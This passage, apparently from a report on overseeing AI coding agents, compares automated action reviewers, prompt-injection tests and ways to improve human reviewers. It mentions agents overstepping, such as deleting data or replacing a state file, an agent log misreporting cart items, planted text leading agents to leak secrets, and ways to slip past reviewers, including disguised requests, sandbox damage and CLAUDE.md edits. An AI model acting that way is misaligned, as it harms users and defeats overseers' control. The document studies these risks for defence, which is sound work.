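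Auto-review has a similar weakness. Trębacz and colleagues report that it denied 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped while trying to help, compared with 99.3% of cases in which planted text led the agent to run outside code, reveal secrets or upload data. The second figure fell to 90.2% when they added cases of deletion and data tampering, though they considered most of the additional misses too minor to block. Each company wrote its own test, so these percentages don't show which of the two products is better.

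To measure false alarms, OpenAI looked at requests that users had approved and found that auto-review approved 99.1% of them. This is a good measure of how rarely auto-review interrupts people, but a weaker measure of its accuracy, because users approve nearly everything, including some requests they should refuse.

The same caution applies to blocks in everyday use. About 10% of recent sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false alarm rate of 0.4% per action, about 10% of 26-action sessions would contain a false block. The Gusto figure therefore doesn't show whether many of the blocks were useful or almost none were.

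### Real sessions and planted attacks

Anthropic also compared manually approved sessions with auto mode sessions, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It included only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a production database, and separately graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm graded 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

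Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill, caution or type of work. Someone changing a live database might have kept manual approval because the work was risky, which would make manual review look worse than it is. Anthropic's model may also have graded some sessions wrongly.

A bigger problem is that the percentages describe flagged sessions rather than all sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, about 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions would contain severe unrequested harm, making auto mode slightly worse. Without the flagging rates, the comparison can't show which mode leads to less harm per session.

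Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, tested the classifier more directly by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It showed Anthropic some of the attacks that had worked, and Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the environment, such as whether a repository was public. Apollo then tested again, including on attacks it had not shown Anthropic, and the miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%.

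The secret attacks are the better test, because Anthropic could not tune the classifier to them. The new version caught about half of the secret attacks that the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the old version had also missed 12% of the secret attacks, the new one would miss about 8%. That is an improvement, but the results don't show whether the stricter classifier blocked more harmless work. An attacker who studied the new version might find different weaknesses.

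To test prompt injection, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 scenarios ten times each. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as stolen data or financial fraud. The figure for Claude without a reviewer is an average across Anthropic's latest models.

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without an automated reviewer | Attacks that succeeded with one |
|---|---|---|
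| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0.09% | 0 of 720 for each model |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Auto mode contributed little to the zeros, because the Claude models resisted almost every attack without it. If the average covers the same three models, only about two attacks in 2,160 succeeded when auto mode was off. Auto-review made a much larger difference, reducing successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 137 to 42, or by about 69%. The test therefore supports choosing a model that resists injection, but it shows very little about how well auto mode would protect an agent that had already followed a planted instruction.

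If the ten runs of each scenario tended to end the same way, the test amounts to about 72 independent trials, and zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 4%. The attackers had prepared their attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so attacks designed for the newer models might do better. The comparison with OpenAI was soon out of date, because Trajectory Labs used the versions available on 17 July and OpenAI released a new version of auto-review about a week before Anthropic published the results.

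Anthropic ran or commissioned all of these tests and used them to justify its new default. Apollo's secret attacks and Trajectory Labs' scenarios are more convincing than the session comparison because Anthropic had less ability to tune the product to them. Outside researchers would still need to choose the cases and publish both the false alarms and the misses.

### The case for automation

An automated reviewer does not get bored, and auto mode's block rate stayed flat through the sessions in which testers refused fewer and fewer commands. An automated reviewer is also fast enough to check every action it receives, while agents now produce more work than people can check. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) argue that the volume of AI-written code quickly exceeds what people can review thoroughly.

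Automation can also leave people more time for the decisions that remain. In OpenAI's example, a user who spent ten seconds on each of 720 requests would need two hours. If automation left only three requests, the user could spend ten minutes on each and finish in half an hour. Users may not actually spend that long, though.

For many users, the realistic alternative to automated review is hardly any review. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have used the mode that skips permission checks or told the software not to ask again about a shell command. Auto mode is a clear improvement for someone who would otherwise let every command run.

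### The case against

An agent and its reviewer may misunderstand a request in the same way. Auto mode's classifier is a Claude model that checks the work of another Claude model, and auto-review uses one Codex agent to check another. Trębacz and colleagues argue that separating the roles helps, because the main agent is trying to finish the task and may treat the boundary as an obstacle. A separate role removes that pressure but does not give the second model different knowledge, so if both mistake a shared database for a test copy, the review is unlikely to catch the error.

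This may partly explain why both products do worse on overeager actions than on data theft, though overeager actions are also harder to judge. A company could check by testing its reviewer on equally dangerous actions from its own agent and from another company's. If the reviewer missed more of the actions from its own agent, a reviewer built on a different model would be worth the extra cost.

The automated reviewer also checks actions against what the user asked for, so it offers less protection when the request itself is wrong. If a user explicitly orders the deletion of the wrong database, that order may lift a block that would otherwise have stopped it. A colleague who knows the system might ask whether the user meant the other database. Anthropic's session comparison excludes such cases because it counts only harm that users had not explicitly requested.

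Attackers can target the automated reviewer too. OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that human and automated testers misled auto-review into approving commands. They also warn that auto-review won't reliably stop a model that hides its intentions, because the model could make a request that looks harmless or do damage inside the sandbox, where nobody reviews it. Auto mode's classifier reads less untrusted text, but it still reads CLAUDE.md, so a team should control who can edit that file. When thousands of customers use the same reviewer, one weakness may expose them all, whereas human reviewers make more varied mistakes.

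Some cases still reach people. After a long run without interruptions, a user may get a prompt only because the agent has failed several times to find an acceptable way forward. The user then has to work out what happened over the past few hours and, as Mitchell and colleagues warn, may be out of practice. But a user who gets one prompt a day has more reason to take it seriously than a user who gets 200. OpenAI's example does not show which effect is stronger, because it does not show how well users judged the three requests that reached them.

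### Changes to production systems

Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. In its documentation, it also advises against replacing review of sensitive operations with auto mode. This advice fits the evidence, since a miss rate of several per cent may be tolerable when a mistake wastes an hour's work but not when it could delete a company's customer records.

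Some customers in Vorwerck's article already divide their work this way. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, switches out of auto mode when a session touches live infrastructure and checks each action by hand. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all his coding but reads the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health configured auto mode so that it doesn't approve emails or Slack messages. Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so they show sensible ways to use the product rather than typical ones.

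Switching modes by hand works only if the user remembers to do it before the dangerous step. A rule that always requires the user's approval for certain commands is more reliable, and according to Anthropic's documentation, such rules still apply in auto mode. But these rules match commands as written, so an agent might reach the same result through a script they don't cover. A company can avoid this problem by withholding production credentials from the agent until a person has approved the change.

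## What helps reviewers catch more?

People still approve or reject many of the riskiest agent actions, and experiments suggest they let many dangerous ones through. Several remedies might improve their judgement, but most of the evidence for these remedies comes from other kinds of work.

| Remedy | Tested with AI agents? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer, larger decisions, such as approving a plan | Yes | The agent may depart from the plan |
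| Evidence that tests the agent's claim | Yes, in small studies | Someone has to work out what would disprove the claim |
| Judging before seeing the advice | Only outside AI agents | Slower reviews, which people dislike |
| Breaks and rotation | Only outside AI agents | More staff |
| An independent second reviewer | Only outside AI agents | Twice the review time and more false stops |
| Regular planted test cases | Only outside AI agents | Time spent on fake alerts |

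### Fewer, larger decisions

A user who answers 50 permission prompts may give each one very little thought. If the agent shows its plan before acting, the user can think about the whole task once. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) calls this plan preview. It also describes step confirmation, in which the agent stops before an action that is irreversible, ambiguous or outside its usual scope. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest batch review, where the agent finishes a unit of work and presents all the changes together so the reviewer can see how they relate.

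Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that they engage with them, but they may still overlook a plan's dangers. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to oversee agents that operate a computer, in which the choice of method affected how many problematic actions users were exposed to more than how well they corrected them. Reviewing a plan may therefore prevent some problems without making people better at recognising them.

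A plan can also be sound when the user approves it and become dangerous later. Grigorev would probably have approved a plan to find and delete the duplicates, because he had asked for that. The danger arose when the agent replaced the state file. Approving a whole plan at once also makes each mistake more serious, since one careless approval may let 50 commands run instead of one. Software can reduce this risk by comparing each action with the approved plan and asking again if the agent departs from it. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* argues that a company should explicitly assign a rule to each of payments, deletions, credentials, permission changes and outside messages, though the rules can differ.

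### Evidence that tests the agent's claim

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) describes two problems with relying on an agent's report. The first is compression, where a short summary of many steps leaves out the decisive one. The second is substitution, where the system that took the action also produces the explanation and the checks that justify it.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each, using a Microsoft agent that can operate a web browser. In the first, participants had the agent do errands such as ordering a pizza. One participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, although the browser showed only two. Another task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and participants working with the agent got this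 wrong in 10 of 12 attempts.

In the second study, participants judged finished answers using different summaries. They found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary of the task's specification. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A sensible process can still include a badly executed step, which is another reason not to rely on plans alone.

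The third study tested a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy hardly changed (0.18). Twelve people are too few to rule out a moderate gain in accuracy. When participants missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85). This is a concern because a reviewer who feels sure has little reason to ask for help.

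Evidence is useful only if it could show that the claim is false. If an agent reports that a backup succeeded, a summary of the backup job adds little, but restoring a file from the backup tests the claim. One participant in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues noticed that the supplied example did not check whether the code treated capital and small letters alike, tested this, and found that the code failed. Others asked the agent to write the tests, which helps only if the person understands what those tests cover. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that software could show what a passed check establishes and which requirements nobody has tested.

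The best support for this remedy comes from the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, whose volunteers judged requests better when they could see the user's original restriction and a linked history. The researchers chose that evidence, but at work a monitor might have to choose it from a long log. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tests this ability. The monitor reads a real coding session and must pick out a consequential decision that the user needed to confirm, such as deleting saved data during a clean-up. For each decision, the test specifies the smallest set of log entries needed to judge it. All the cases come from sessions in which the user later objected, so the test leaves out decisions that nobody noticed. It also measures only the monitors, so a good score would not show that people judge better with a monitor's help.

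### Judging before seeing the advice

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that makes people stop and think. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, which use checklists for this purpose. For agent alerts, the software could hide the monitor's severity grade and the agent's explanation until the analyst has recorded a verdict. This would prevent the analyst from anchoring on them, and would make it possible to count how often analysts abandoned a correct judgement after seeing them.

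The best-known evidence comes from *To Trust or to Think* (2021), in which Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos gave people AI advice on decisions about food. They tested forcing functions, such as making participants decide before seeing the advice. These reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations, but participants gave the worst ratings to the versions that worked best. A company that chooses a review screen by asking reviewers which one they like could therefore pick a less effective one.

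In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to agent oversight. They asked 214 people to review AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Some participants answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither.

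Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively. Participants who answered them overlooked significantly fewer errors than those who answered the what-if questions, but not significantly fewer than the control group. After adjustment for differences between participants and tasks, their odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half those of the control group (odds ratio 0.45). Because the raw and adjusted results differ in direction, the experiment gives little reason to add such questions to an approval screen. It also did not test having reviewers decide before seeing the plan, because participants answered the questions after seeing it.

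Having analysts record a verdict before they see the monitor's grade is still worth trying on severe alerts, where the grade could easily sway them. If the team did this for all alerts, and it added one minute to each of 240 alerts a day, they would lose four hours of review time daily.

### Breaks and rotation

In Mackworth's vigilance test, a half-hour break restored people's performance. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks and shorter shifts for people who oversee agents, citing US limits on flight crews' hours. Keeping one person at a screen around the clock takes about 4.2 full-time staff (168 hours a week divided by 40). Having two people alternate every half-hour would double that, unless the person off watch could do other useful work. Reviewers can also lose information at each handover, as OpenAI's teams did in July.

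Breaks should help most when someone watches a live feed, because the evidence that vigilance declines over time is strongest for that kind of task. Someone who answers prompts while coding may need a limit on the number of prompts instead, though Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session.

Rotation can mean changing tasks as well as people. In a 1996 flight simulation by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, people who took over a monitoring task from the automation for ten minutes were better at detecting its failures afterwards. A software company could similarly have reviewers do some of the agent's work each week. This would also slow the loss of skill that Mitchell and colleagues warn about, though the agent could have done the work faster.

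### A second reviewer

Many breast screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram. A company could likewise have two people judge each severe alert and stop the agent if either objects. If each person catches 70% of harmful cases and their mistakes are unrelated, together they will catch 91% (1 − 0.3²).

Two reviewers' mistakes will probably be related even if they never speak, because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose half the cases are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer has a 95% chance of catching an easy case and a 45% chance of catching a hard one. Each reviewer catches 70% overall. But the pair misses about 30% of the hard cases (0.55²) and almost none of the easy ones, so together they catch about 85%.

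Using two reviewers also stops more harmless work. If each wrongly stops 5% of harmless actions, together they can stop almost 10%. The second reviewer should not see the first verdict, which could influence their own. Giving the reviewers different evidence would help even more. For example, one could read the agent's log while the other inspects the affected system. Mitchell and colleagues add that a person who benefits from an approval should not give it. This takes less work than a second review but requires someone with no stake in the task.

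### Planted test cases

Airport security staff look for weapons in X-ray images of luggage, and almost every bag is harmless. In threat image projection, software inserts a picture of a weapon into the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener either reports it or lets the bag through, and then the software reveals that the weapon was not real. The airport can therefore measure how many threats its staff find without waiting for an attack.

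Planted alerts could do the same for people who oversee agents. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers was similar, but it was a single study. A regular programme might improve performance as well as measure it, because reviewers who approved a planted case would learn of the mistake immediately. They learn almost nothing about their misses from everyday work. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed more hidden defects after seeing their earlier results. One said they checked more thoroughly because the failure suggested "there might be a trap in the questions".

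The same reaction can distort a measurement, especially if planted cases are very frequent. Suppose five reviewers read 240 alerts a day, of which about two are harmful. If the company replaces one ordinary alert a day with a planted one, the share that appear harmful rises from 0.9% to about 1.3%, and collecting 50 results takes ten working weeks. If it plants 24 a day, it has 50 results within three days, but about 11% of the alerts appear harmful. People miss fewer targets when targets are common, so the reviewers would probably do better than usual. A company that ran this test for only a week would overestimate its normal catch rate. Reading 24 fake alerts at ten minutes each would also take four hours a day from real ones.

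Planted cases can also mislead if they are too obvious. If they all come from the same test account, reviewers learn to recognise it. Even without such a clue, scores depend heavily on how hard the cases are, as they did in the coding experiment, so a company could get almost any score it wanted by choosing the cases. A fair set would include past incidents, near misses and new attacks by an internal team, with separate results for each type. The software also has to intercept reviewers' decisions on planted alerts, or a fake alert could lead someone to shut down a real system.

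### Measuring a review team

Suppose that reviewers catch 35 of 50 planted alerts, counting an alert as caught only if they stopped or escalated it in time. Their catch rate is 70%, but another 50 alerts could easily give a different result. The Wilson method gives a range for the true rate:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.7), n is the number of planted alerts (50) and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The resulting range is about 56% to 81%. If reviewers caught 140 of 200, the rate would still be 70%, but the range would narrow to about 63% to 76%.

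These ranges are so wide that many apparent improvements may be chance, including a rise from 70% to 80% if the team catches 40 of 50 the next time. The company would need nearly 300 planted cases in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of that size. Individual scores are even less reliable. A reviewer who catches seven of ten could have a true rate anywhere from 40% to 89%, so ten cases are too few to base a performance review on.

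The company also has to measure how often reviewers stop harmless actions, because a reviewer who stops everything will catch every harmful action. Suppose the team catches 70% of harmful actions and stops 10% of harmless ones, and after training it catches 90% but stops 40% of harmless ones. The reviewers have become more suspicious, but their ability to tell harmful actions from harmless ones, called sensitivity (d′), has fallen slightly, from about 1.8 to 1.5. A company might still prefer the second result if missing a harmful action could do serious damage.

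Even a narrow range describes only the kind of cases in the test. An attacker may use a method that nobody thought to plant.

### Warning signs

Planted cases give results slowly, so Mitchell and colleagues propose watching reviewers' behaviour as well. One warning sign is review time that falls while the approval rate stays the same. Another is review time that does not grow as the agent's work becomes more complex. A reviewer who disagrees with the agent less and less, or who stops asking for more information when the stakes rise, may also have stopped checking. Mitchell and colleagues also propose checking whether the agent's messages become more confident or easier to skim as the reviewer tires.

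Mitchell and colleagues did not test these signs, and nobody appears to have validated them on people who review agent alerts. The coding experiment comes closest to doing so. Participants who fixed a hidden defect spent longer on the task than those who missed it. They also went without typing for more of that time (62% versus 43%), possibly because they were reading or thinking. Time on task was a much better guide to success than eye movements, and heart and breathing measurements from a watch did not distinguish success from failure.

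Unlike their confidence, participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked gave some indication of success when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen people caught one hidden defect and missed another, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough, on a five-point scale, for the one they caught. A company might therefore learn more by comparing each reviewer with their own usual behaviour than by comparing everyone with a single standard.

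These results don't provide a threshold at which a company should intervene. An experienced reviewer may become faster without becoming careless, and fewer disagreements may mean the agent has improved. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that these measures are a form of workplace surveillance, which a manager could use to judge employees' performance. Reviewers who know the company times them can leave an alert open while they do something else, so the recorded time no longer shows how long they spent on the review. A company could reasonably start by checking whether the signs predict misses on planted cases, and until then treat them as a reason to offer a break.

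### What the law asks

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

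For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, the law also requires at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as machinery. An ordinary coding agent would usually fall outside both groups, so Article 14 would not have governed most of the incidents described here.

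Article 14 also sets no minimum catch rate. It requires that people be able to remain aware of automation bias, but simple instructions do not reliably prevent complacency. A stop button would not have helped OpenAI's staff in June either, because they saw no need to stop. Mitchell and colleagues similarly criticize governance frameworks in general for listing overseers' duties with little attention to whether people can realistically perform them.

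Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, developed this objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 policies and argued that they rely on people to do things that the evidence suggests people cannot do, and that they also legitimise flawed systems. An agency can adopt a questionable algorithm because a person will check it, and the agency and the vendor can blame that person when something goes wrong. The same could happen if a company gave an AI agent access to customer records because an employee approves every action.

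Lawmakers could answer part of this objection by tying the duty to measured performance. Green himself proposes requiring agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. A regulator might require 95% confidence that reviewers catch at least 60% of planted cases. The team that caught 35 of 50 would fail because its range starts at 56%, while a team that caught 70 of 100 would just pass. Someone outside the company would have to choose the cases, since the company would benefit from easy ones.

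A performance requirement would expose oversight that exists only on paper, and 13.6% would fail almost any standard. But the requirement would not settle whether an organisation should use the system. Reviewers could catch nearly every departure from an agency's rules even if the rules were unfair, and a good test result might then make the system harder to challenge.
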